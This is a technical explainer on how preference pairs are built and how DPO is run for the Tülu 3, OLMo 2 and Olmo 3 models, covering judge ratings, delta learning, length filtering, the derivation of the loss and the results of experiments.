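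The scoring guides weight accuracy heavily, because helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness all depend partly on whether the response is correct. A single factual error can therefore lower three of the four scores. On honesty, a confident but entirely wrong answer gets 1, "I don't know" gets 3, and a correct but hesitant answer gets 4. Breaking a formatting instruction mainly lowers the instruction-following score, which is a quarter of the mean.

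Suppose the prompt is "Explain in exactly two sentences why the sky is blue." The responses and ratings below are invented:

| Model | Response | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Correct and detailed, but three sentences long | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Correct but hesitant, two sentences | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
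| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Two sentences with a small error | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| MPT 7B Chat | Claims that the sky reflects the sea | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Qwen's response has the highest mean score, so it becomes the chosen response even though it is a sentence too long. Each of the other three is equally likely to be the rejected one. Pairing Qwen's response with MPT's trains the model to prefer a true explanation to a false one, but pairing it with Gemma's trains the model to prefer a response that ignores the instruction to one that follows it. DPO uses only the chosen and rejected labels, so it treats a gap of 0.25 in mean score the same as a gap of 3.

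In each on-policy pair, one response comes from the SFT model, so here the Tülu response would have to be the rejected one.

Geng and Lambert report that the Olmo 3 pipeline deliberately included weak models and used the worst response as the rejected one, rather than drawing one at random.

### The final mixes and their on-policy part

Each of the two main model sizes has its own preference mix, though most of the ingredients are the same:

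| Source of the prompts | Pairs | In the 8B mix | In the 70B mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT mixture, on-policy pairs | 19,444 | Yes | Yes |
| SFT mixture, off-policy pairs | 96,911 | Yes | Yes |
| IF-augmented (older instructions with added constraints) | 65,530 | Yes | Yes |
| WildChat IF (user prompts that contain constraints) | 10,792 | Yes | Yes |
| WildChat, reused from SFT | 17,207 | Yes | Yes |
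| WildChat, unused in SFT | 82,783 | No | Yes |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 | Yes | Yes |
| Persona IF (persona instructions with constraints) | 19,890 | Yes | No |
| Total | 354,192 | 271,409 | 334,302 |

The explicitly on-policy pairs make up only 7% of the 8B mix and 6% of the 70B mix. Even among the pairs built from SFT prompts, off-policy pairs outnumber on-policy ones five to one. Most pairs in the dataset compare two responses by other models, although Lambert and colleagues describe it as on-policy.

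An experiment on the 8B model supports including on-policy pairs. The team built three kinds of dataset from one set of SFT prompts. In the first, other models wrote every response. In the second, each pair had one response from the initial 8B SFT model and one from another model. The third combined the first two in proportions meant to spread the responses evenly across models. After DPO, the aggregate score was higher with on-policy data than with purely off-policy data.

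That even spread may be why the on-policy share is so small, since the SFT model is only one of 22 models in the pool. The experiment supports adding some on-policy pairs but doesn't establish that 7% is the best amount or show why they help. An 8B SFT model is weaker than many models in the pool, so its response will often be the rejected one, and much worse than the chosen one. That gap in quality could account for some of the benefit.

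The team removed the UltraFeedback prompts that came from TruthfulQA, one of its benchmarks, and from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations with doubtful legal provenance. This left about 42,000 of the original 64,000 prompts. The team kept only the prompts and generated new responses and ratings for them.

### Pairs for instructions with constraints

The three sets that target precise instruction following make up 35% of the 8B preference mix, compared with 3% of the SFT mixture. For one of them, Persona IF, the team made the rejected responses break a constraint by design:

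1. Start with an example from the persona SFT data, which has a prompt, its constraints and a response.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the prompt so that one constraint no longer applies.
3. Generate a response to the rewritten prompt.
4. Return to the original prompt, with the original response as chosen and the new response as rejected.

For example, a prompt might ask for a packing list in exactly five bullet points, without commas. GPT-4o drops the rule about commas, and the response to the new prompt is probably a good list of five points with a few commas. The two responses differ mainly in whether they follow the comma rule, so the pair gives a clearer training signal than one whose responses also differ in length, accuracy and style. The method can fail because a short packing list may contain no commas even when the prompt allows them, and then the rejected response breaks no rule.

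The IF-augmented set combines instructions from the Tülu 2 mixture with the kinds of constraints IFEval uses. Its pairs come from the ordinary pipeline, with GPT-4o as the judge. The team also generated more than 66,000 additional pairs and used a program to check whether the chosen responses met their constraints. Only about 26,000 pairs passed.

The response the judge rated highest therefore failed its constraint in about 60% of the pairs. In some cases, all four responses may have failed. In others, a response that met the constraint may have lost to one that was better on the other three aspects, as in the example about the sky.

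Removing the failures brought little benefit. Adding the 26,000 verified pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point and slightly lowered the average score. Persona IF raised IFEval much more, with little loss in the average. Combining the two gave the best IFEval score but a slightly lower average, so the team chose Persona IF and the unverified IF-augmented set for the 8B model. If the 65,530 pairs in the final mix fail as often as the ones in the test, the preferred response breaks its constraint in about 40,000 of them.

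For the third set, WildChat IF, GPT-4 picked out real user prompts that already contained constraints.

The team also made persona preference pairs for math and code. Neither set improved the benchmarks it targeted, and both slightly lowered the average, so the team left them out. The team trained on math again in the RLVR stage.

As with the persona SFT data, a higher IFEval score could reflect practice on IFEval's own types of constraint. The team built a separate benchmark, IFEval-OOD, from 52 other constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The scores before and after the whole DPO stage were:

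| Model | IFEval after SFT | IFEval after DPO | IFEval-OOD after SFT | IFEval-OOD after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 17.6 | 23.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 82.1 | 82.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |

The 8B model improved on both benchmarks, so it probably learned something more general than IFEval's constraints. The 70B model's scores barely changed. Its mix doesn't include Persona IF, but the model also started from a much higher IFEval score, so comparing the two sizes doesn't isolate the effect of that data. After DPO, both models still fail about three quarters of the unfamiliar constraints.

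### More pairs and different prompts

DPO scores on several benchmarks rose as the team added pairs with new prompts. The team then used the original UltraFeedback dataset to test whether adding pairs from the same prompts would work as well. Each prompt has four responses, which can form six pairs, so 64,000 prompts can yield up to 384,000 pairs. The team trained on 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs, keeping the prompts the same.

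On average, the model trained on 383,000 pairs did about as well as the one trained on 64,000. Scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and DROP (a reading comprehension test) fell slightly as the number of pairs grew. Generating more pairs from existing responses takes almost no extra work, but it adds only new comparisons, not new tasks or text.

The benefit of new prompts also carried over, on average, to the unseen benchmarks, but math was an exception. The preference data improved scores more reliably on MATH, where answers are usually in the typesetting language LaTeX, than on DeepMind Mathematics, where they aren't. Part of this apparent overfitting is due to format, because the models tended to use LaTeX on both benchmarks, which often disrupted their reasoning on DeepMind Mathematics and prevented the scoring program from finding the answer.

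It is less clear whether prompts should be new to the model. In one comparison, new prompts gave slightly better results than 100,000 prompts from the same sources that had been used in SFT. With WildChat, however, adding only prompts used in SFT gave a better average than adding both those and new ones. The final 70B mix still uses both kinds of WildChat prompt. The differences are too small to support a firm rule.

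### Judges and regenerated datasets

The choice of judge made little difference. The team had five models rate the same 10,000 prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, then trained a DPO model on each set of labels:

| Judge | Average score | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
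| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The averages are within 0.7 points of each other. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o largely because it was easy to use, cheaper per request and fast on large batches. On this evidence, someone who wants to avoid OpenAI's models could use Llama 3.1 405B with almost no loss.

The narrow range may mean that the judges agree on most pairs, in which case any of them will do. It may also mean that 10,000 pairs, less than 4% of the final 8B mix, are too few for differences in the labels to have much effect. A model trained on random labels would have helped distinguish these explanations, because its score would show how much the labels matter.

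Changing the responses as well as the labels had a clearer benefit. The team ran the prompts from UltraFeedback and two other preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, through its own pipeline, and training on the regenerated pairs gave better results than training on the originals. Since the prompts were the same, the improvement must come from the newer responses, the new ratings or both. The responses seem the more likely cause because the choice of judge made little difference.

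The final mixes also beat the original UltraFeedback dataset, by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 points at 70B. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the gain is larger at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's responses come from models weaker than the model being trained. If so, a preference dataset loses value as models improve, even if its prompts and labels are good.

### Choosing a mix from small differences

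To assemble the 8B mix, the team tried many combinations of these sources. The published averages range from 60.5 to 62.3. Some of the most informative ones all start with pairs from SFT prompts, IF-augmented and WildChat IF:

| Added to those three | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.59 |
| UltraFeedback prompts | 61.83 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, reused WildChat | 62.27 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, reused WildChat, Persona IF | 61.99 |
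| UltraFeedback prompts, reused and unused WildChat | 61.55 |

The final 8B mix uses the ingredients in the fourth row. That row's average is about 0.3 points below the highest, a loss the team accepted for better instruction following. The 70B mix uses the ingredients in the last row, which scored lowest of the five on the 8B model. Either the best mix depends on model size, or the differences between these rows are mostly noise.

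The second explanation is plausible. The combination in the third row seems to appear twice in the published results, with scores of 62.27 and 61.25. If both runs used the same data, repeating a run can change the score by a point, which is more than the range of scores in the table. Choosing the best of many runs also favors runs that scored high by chance.

The team published a comparison of random seeds for SFT but not for DPO, so these results don't show whether a 0.3-point difference between two preference mixes is real. The 3.3-point improvement over UltraFeedback at 70B is more convincing, but its exact size is uncertain without repeated runs.

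More seeds wouldn't solve every problem, because the ranking of two mixes can depend on the training settings. At 70B, the team compared its best mix with an earlier one at two learning rates:

| Learning rate | Earlier mix | Best mix |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

The earlier mix is ahead by 1.6 points at the higher learning rate but behind by 3.2 at the lower one. Someone who tested only at the higher rate would have kept the wrong mix. A fair comparison requires finding the best learning rate for each dataset separately, which multiplies the number of runs.

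The effect of preference tuning also depends on the SFT checkpoint. In their account of the work on Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert describe a weaker SFT model that far outperformed a stronger one after both went through DPO. The Tülu 3 team ran several of its preference experiments on early checkpoints, so a dataset that helped those checkpoints might not have helped the final SFT model by the same amount.

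### OLMo 2's own pairs

A preference dataset made with Tülu's responses would have been entirely off-policy for OLMo 2. Walsh and colleagues therefore reran the pipeline with responses from development versions of the OLMo 2 SFT models. They built the 7B and 13B datasets separately so that each model could learn from responses by a model of its own size.

The team also changed the model pool, which now has 20 models of different families and sizes, all with licenses that the team considered permissive. The labels still came from a proprietary model, the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o that had rated the Tülu 3 responses, and it rated the same four aspects. As in Tülu 3, the response with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and the team sampled the rejected one from the rest.

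OLMo 2's prompts differ slightly from Tülu 3's. The 7B model uses about 366,700 prompts and the 13B model about 377,700, and binarization gives one pair per prompt. The 7B dataset is therefore 35% larger than the mix for Tülu 3 8B.

The team used the same on-policy method to make the data for the 1B and 32B models. For the 32B model, they also filtered the chosen responses for date cutoffs and inconsistent math answers, using the filters from the later SFT mixture. Rejected responses need these filters less because DPO trains the model to favor the chosen responses over them.

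## Preference pairs from a strong and a weak model in Olmo 3

Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 each used about twenty models to write responses and GPT-4o to rate them. For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 used no judge model. A large model wrote the chosen response to every prompt, and a small model wrote the rejected one.

This method, delta learning, comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). They argue that DPO can learn from the gap in quality between two responses (the delta), even when neither is better than what the model being trained would write. SFT can't improve a model with such responses, because it only makes the model more like its examples.

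### Learning from a difference

The simplest experiment treats the number of bold section headings in a response as its quality. When a prompt asks for bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct writes 5.9 of them on average. The team trained it on responses with two or three:

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
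| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model toward writing three headings. DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two pushed the model far beyond anything in the data, until it turned nearly every word into a heading. The training signal clearly comes from the difference between the two responses, but that difference only favors more headings and doesn't indicate how many are too many.

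A second experiment tested general quality. For 50,000 prompts, the team used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own responses as the chosen ones and responses from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B as the rejected ones. They then trained the 8B model on these pairs with DPO, so no chosen response was better than what it could already write. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 1.1-point difference between the two DPO runs is better evidence of an effect than the 0.4-point gain, which is barely larger than the range across seeds in Tülu 3's 8B SFT runs.

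### Small models against the Tülu 3 data

The main experiment replaced the Tülu 3 preference data. Geng and colleagues started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model and used the same prompts, minus duplicates, which left 264,806. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct the rejected ones. The team also tried a smaller Qwen pair and a Llama pair:

| Preference data | Average score of the model behind the chosen responses | Average after DPO | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
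|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 80.4 |

All three sets improved the model. The best one scored 0.4 points higher than the Tülu 3 data, too small a lead to call it better, but it was much cheaper to make. Writing its responses took about 6% as much computation, and the team avoided spending roughly $10,000 on GPT-4o ratings.

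Qwen 2.5 3B counts as weak because it is only about as good as the SFT model on average, but it scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the SFT model's score. So the MATH gain could come partly from imitating a model that is better at math. Such imitation can't explain the IFEval gain, because Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 64.0 on IFEval and the trained model reached 78.6.

DPO on the Llama pairs also raised the SFT model's GSM8K score, from 76.0 to 81.5, even though Llama 3.2 3B itself scores only 75.7. SFT on the same 3B responses lowered the score to 70.3, and SFT on the 1B responses lowered it to 46.4, according to slides on the website of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training from human feedback.

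When the team read through the Qwen pairs, they found that the advantage of the 3B responses varied from pair to pair. Sometimes only the 3B model got the answer right. It sometimes gave more detail on factual questions, and on questions with short answers it sometimes wrote out its reasoning while the 1.5B model gave only the answer.

The stronger model in a pair can also be worse than the weaker one in some respects. Training on the best Qwen pairs lowered the average over six safety benchmarks from 93.2 to 85.5, compared with 87.3 for the Tülu 3 data. Most of the drop was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO passed this weakness on to the trained model.

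### How large the gap should be

To vary the gap, the team paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, in all 21 combinations, always using the larger model's response as the preferred one. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on the 1-to-5 scale from Tülu 3. Scores after DPO rose as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

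The quality of the chosen responses mattered less. Once they were about as good as the SFT model's own, further improvement helped little. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the SFT model, produced a smaller gain than expected from the quality gap between them and the rejected responses.

Training on responses from the 72B model paired with responses from either the 32B or the 14B model made the SFT model worse. In both runs, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell together. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially damaging when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behavior.

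Model size is a crude label because the smaller model sometimes writes the better response. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models. Relabeling those pairs with GPT-4o's choices did not improve the average score, which was 62.9, compared with 63.4 for labels based on size. The same two Qwen models also worked for OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 55.0 after DPO on their responses and 54.8 after DPO on its own preference data.

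### Why a difference between two weak models can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. The student (θ₀), the two teachers (θ_c and θ_r) and the correct rule (θ\*) are each a vector of d numbers. A teacher with vector θ labels an input x as 1 if ⟨θ, x⟩ ≥ 0 and as 0 otherwise. With random inputs, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and θ\*. If α is the cosine of that angle, the accuracy is 1 − arccos(α)/π.

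Training makes the chosen teacher's label more likely and the rejected teacher's label less likely:

L = −[log p(y_c|x) − log p(y_r|x)]

When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student doesn't change. When they disagree, the student moves toward the chosen teacher's label. Averaged over all inputs, the updates point along

v = θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

The component of v along θ\* is α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate than the rejected one, even if both are poor.

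Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Their cosines with the right direction are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. If the student imitated the better teacher for long enough, its accuracy would fall to 70%. But the difference between the teachers has a component of 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28 in the right direction.

The difference also contains both teachers' errors, which could reinforce the student's own. But unrelated errors are almost perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so this rarely has much effect. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

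The guarantee only covers a limited amount of training. If all the errors in this example are perpendicular, the student peaks at about 80.2% and then declines. With endless training it would point along v, which is only about 57% accurate. The proof therefore explains how the direction can be right, but not why language models gain several points. Two models from the same family may share many errors, which subtraction would cancel, allowing a larger gain.

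### Dolci Think DPO

Ai2 used delta learning for Olmo 3 Think because imitation had stopped improving the model and because few open models write out long reasoning, so the team couldn't assemble a varied pool of models like the one for Tülu 3.

Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen3 32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones, both in thinking mode, so each response includes its reasoning. They removed chosen responses that mentioned other developers' models or dealt with irrelevant topics, such as requests for images. They left the rejected responses unfiltered because errors in them may make the contrast more useful. They also removed prompts that overlapped with the evaluations.

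The final set has 200,000 prompts. Most come from Dolci Instruct SFT, the data for the model that answers directly. The sources add up to these shares, shown beside those of Dolci Instruct DPO:

| Category | Dolci Think DPO | Dolci Instruct DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instruction following | 65,314 (33%) | 72,465 (28%) |
| Math | 19,370 (10%) | 27,089 (10%) |
| Coding | 23,384 (12%) | 41,647 (16%) |
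| Safety | 11,881 (6%) | 26,671 (10%) |
| Science | 21,276 (11%) | 35,008 (13%) |
| Multilingual | 4,078 (2%) | 6,523 (3%) |
| Conversations with several turns | – | 10,000 (4%) |
| Other tasks | 20,830 (10%) | 17,338 (7%) |
| Prompts not used in SFT | 33,867 (17%) | 23,181 (9%) |
| Total | 200,000 | 259,922 |

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute to generate and train on, so the team mostly used short, direct responses to search for a good prompt mix. They then generated reasoning responses for the three best mixes and kept the mix that worked best.

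To find out whether the rejected responses were necessary, the team trained a development version of the 7B SFT model in two ways. One run continued SFT on the chosen responses alone, and the other used DPO on the pairs. In the results, AIME 2025 is a math competition and LiveCodeBench a set of programming problems:

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
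| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After further SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven of them and lowered three, with the largest loss on IFEval. DPO also raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at an AIME problem is correct. This suggests the model could solve some problems it couldn't solve before, and wasn't just more consistent on those it already could.

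This is strong evidence that the pairs contain a training signal that SFT on the chosen responses misses. Qwen3 32B is far better than the model in training, so the result doesn't show whether weak chosen responses would be enough. In the earlier Qwen 2.5 experiments, SFT on responses from a stronger model helped. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that it hurt here because the Qwen3 responses were worse than the SFT data the model had already seen, much of which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The comparison also uses only one model for the rejected responses, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the chosen and rejected models had to be this wide.

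### Dolci Instruct DPO

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the preference pairs also had to improve ordinary conversation. The team again generated pairs with Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, this time with thinking mode off, and added pairs rated by a GPT judge.

The Olmo 3 team first built its judged pairs by updating the OLMo 2 pipeline with a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and better models to write the responses. The new pairs did no better than the old ones, probably because almost every model in the new pool was good, which made the chosen and rejected responses too similar.

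The team therefore made the rejected responses worse. They ensured that every set of responses included some from weak models, and they rejected the lowest-rated response instead of drawing one at random. The table gives the average over nine benchmarks for a 7B development model, with separate columns for MATH and for BBH (BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks):

| Preference data | Average | MATH | BBH |
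|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 47.7 |
| OLMo 2 preference data | 55.5 | 71.3 | 55.6 |
| Updated judge and models | 55.4 | 72.2 | 51.2 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 71.6 | 50.4 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 | 79.1 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3 pairs and judged pairs together | 60.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 |

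Together, the two changes to the judged pairs added 2.0 points. The Qwen3 pairs did about as well without a judge, mainly because of a much higher MATH score.

Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of pair complement each other, since the combination beats either kind alone. The size of the gain depends heavily on BBH, where the combination scores at least 13 points higher than either alone. Without BBH, its lead over the Qwen3 pairs shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.0.

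Another 10,000 pairs cover multi-turn conversations. The team extended Tülu 3 preference prompts, either by having a language model write follow-up requests or by adding related questions or paraphrases as earlier turns. The two versions of a conversation differ only in the last response, so the pair doesn't mix a good early turn with a bad later one. The last responses came from either Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B or GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

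Choosing prompts was less intuitive than choosing models. For example, adding more coding prompts lowered coding scores. The team compared nine hand-made mixes with near-uniform sampling and kept the best one.

More pairs didn't always help either. Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising, so the team tuned the number of pairs together with the learning rate. The decline with further training resembles the one in the logistic regression example, although the causes may differ.

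### Controlling length

Preference pairs can also teach a model to write longer responses. LLM judges tend to prefer long responses, and Qwen3 32B tends to write longer ones than Qwen3 0.6B. The chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs.

This bias doesn't affect every pairing of a large and a small model. In the Qwen 2.5 pairs, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. Geng and colleagues think the smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

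For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two responses in each pair differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. They also tried other limits and compared the resulting models' scores and response lengths. The filter made responses substantially shorter but lowered scores on math benchmarks such as AIME and MATH, where long solutions help. The team accepted the lower scores because they almost always preferred the shorter responses in informal tests. The filtered model later proved a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

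### Delta learning and on-policy data

Delta learning seems to conflict with Tülu 3's finding that on-policy data helps. Neither the Qwen 2.5 pairs nor Dolci Think DPO contains a single response from the model in training. But the experiments behind the two claims changed different things:

| Experiment | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, on-policy test | Whether the pairs included responses from the SFT model | Higher average with on-policy pairs |
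| Geng and colleagues, main test | The entire dataset, including the source of the responses, the labels and the gap | 63.4 for Qwen 2.5 pairs, 63.0 for Tülu 3 data |
| Geng and colleagues, own responses | Whether the model's own response was chosen or rejected | 64.3 if chosen, 63.2 if rejected |
| Ettinger and colleagues, Think test | SFT on the chosen responses or DPO on the pairs | 64.5 for SFT, 72.9 for DPO |

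Most of the Tülu 3 pairs are off-policy too, so the main delta learning test didn't compare off-policy data with on-policy data. The result shows that a model can reach that score without on-policy pairs, but adding some to the Qwen data might have raised it further.

The Tülu 3 test has a similar limitation. Adding responses from the relatively weak SFT model probably widened the quality gap as well.

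The experiment with the model's own responses separates the two a little. Every pair in both runs contained an on-policy response, but the average rose only when the better model's response was the chosen one.

Both claims can still be true. On-policy rejected responses let DPO act directly on the model's own mistakes. Olmo 3 7B would probably rarely make many of Qwen3 0.6B's mistakes, yet rejecting them still helped. A direct test would use the same prompts to build four equal-sized datasets, one for each combination of on-policy or off-policy responses and a wide or narrow quality gap. None of these experiments did that, so they support using pairs with a clear quality gap but don't show how much on-policy responses would add.

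## The DPO stage: loss, settings and side effects

DPO has the same objective as InstructGPT, which combines a reward model with reinforcement learning. Its loss follows in a few steps from the reward-model loss and the KL-penalized objective.

### From a reward model to DPO

A reward model gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The training data contains only comparisons, so there has to be a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the choice depend on the difference between the two scores:

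p(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 into 88%. The reward-model loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded choice:

L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, and 2.13 if the scores are swapped. Adding the same number to both scores does not change the loss, and DPO relies on this.

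The KL-penalized objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a given reward, a formula gives the best policy:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an exponential tilt of the reference model's distribution. The tilt multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with one right and one wrong answer at 50% each and β = 1, the products are 0.5 · e ≈ 1.36 for the right answer and 0.5 for the wrong one, so the right answer's probability rises to 1.36/1.86, or 73%.

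To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. For one prompt, the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy doesn't affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

Nobody can compute π\* directly, because Z(x) covers every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ responses of just ten tokens. Reinforcement learning gets around this by sampling responses. DPO eliminates Z(x) instead:

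1. Solve the formula for the reward: r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
2. Subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. Both responses have the same prompt, so the two β log Z(x) terms cancel.
3. Put this difference into the reward-model loss, with the policy being trained in place of π\*.

The result is the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)])

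The quantity inside σ is the margin. The log-ratio between the policy and the reference model serves as the score that a reward model would otherwise provide.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with a weight of β · σ(−margin). This weight starts at 0.5β and falls to 0.12β at a margin of 2, so a pair has less influence once the policy clearly favors the chosen response.

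The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. With β = 0.1, log-ratios of +10 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one give a margin of 2, and so do −10 and −30. In the second case, the chosen response is about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model.

The loss on a single pair also keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. The Bradley–Terry model gives a finite difference in scores only if raters sometimes disagree about the same pair, but Tülu 3's pipeline produces one pair per prompt, with one label. In practice, the policy therefore stays close to the reference model in large part because of the learning rate and the number of epochs.

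### Dividing by length

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, the total rises by 10 for a 200-token response and by 50 for a 1,000-token response. So standard DPO can get a large margin from a long response with a small change per token.

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used length-normalized DPO, partly to counter the preference for long responses that people and LLM judges share:

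L = −log σ((β/|y_c|) log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − (β/|y_r|) log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)])

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The loss now compares average changes per token instead of totals.

Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and a log-ratio of +10, and the rejected response has 400 tokens and a log-ratio of −10:

| Loss | Chosen term | Rejected term | Margin | σ(margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
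| Standard DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.1 · 10 = 1.0 | 0.1 · (−10) = −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Length-normalized DPO, β = 5 | 5 · 10/200 = 0.25 | 5 · (−10)/400 = −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.59 |

Standard DPO multiplies the total log-ratio by β, while the normalized form multiplies the average log-ratio per token, so a normalized β of 5 is not fifty times as strict as a standard β of 0.1. In this pair, it acts like a standard β of 0.025 on the 200-token chosen response and 0.0125 on the 400-token rejected one. It would match a standard β of 0.1 only for responses of 50 tokens.

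Normalizing the loss also changes the gradient. Under standard DPO, both log-probabilities in this pair have a weight of about 0.012. Under the normalized loss, the chosen response has a weight of 0.010, and the rejected one has a weight of 0.005 because it is twice as long.

The normalized loss isn't an exact rewriting of the KL-penalized objective. When two responses differ in length, so do their multipliers, and the log Z(x) terms no longer cancel. The case for normalization therefore has to come from experiments.

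### Comparing the algorithms

Early in the project, the Tülu 3 team tried four algorithms on the original UltraFeedback pairs, starting from an early SFT checkpoint. One of them, SimPO, compares the responses' average log-probabilities without a reference model and requires the chosen response's average to be higher by a set amount. For PPO, the team trained a reward model on the same data.

| Algorithm | Learning rate | β | Epochs | Average score |
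|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| Standard DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0325 | 1 | 54.5 |
| PPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 1 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
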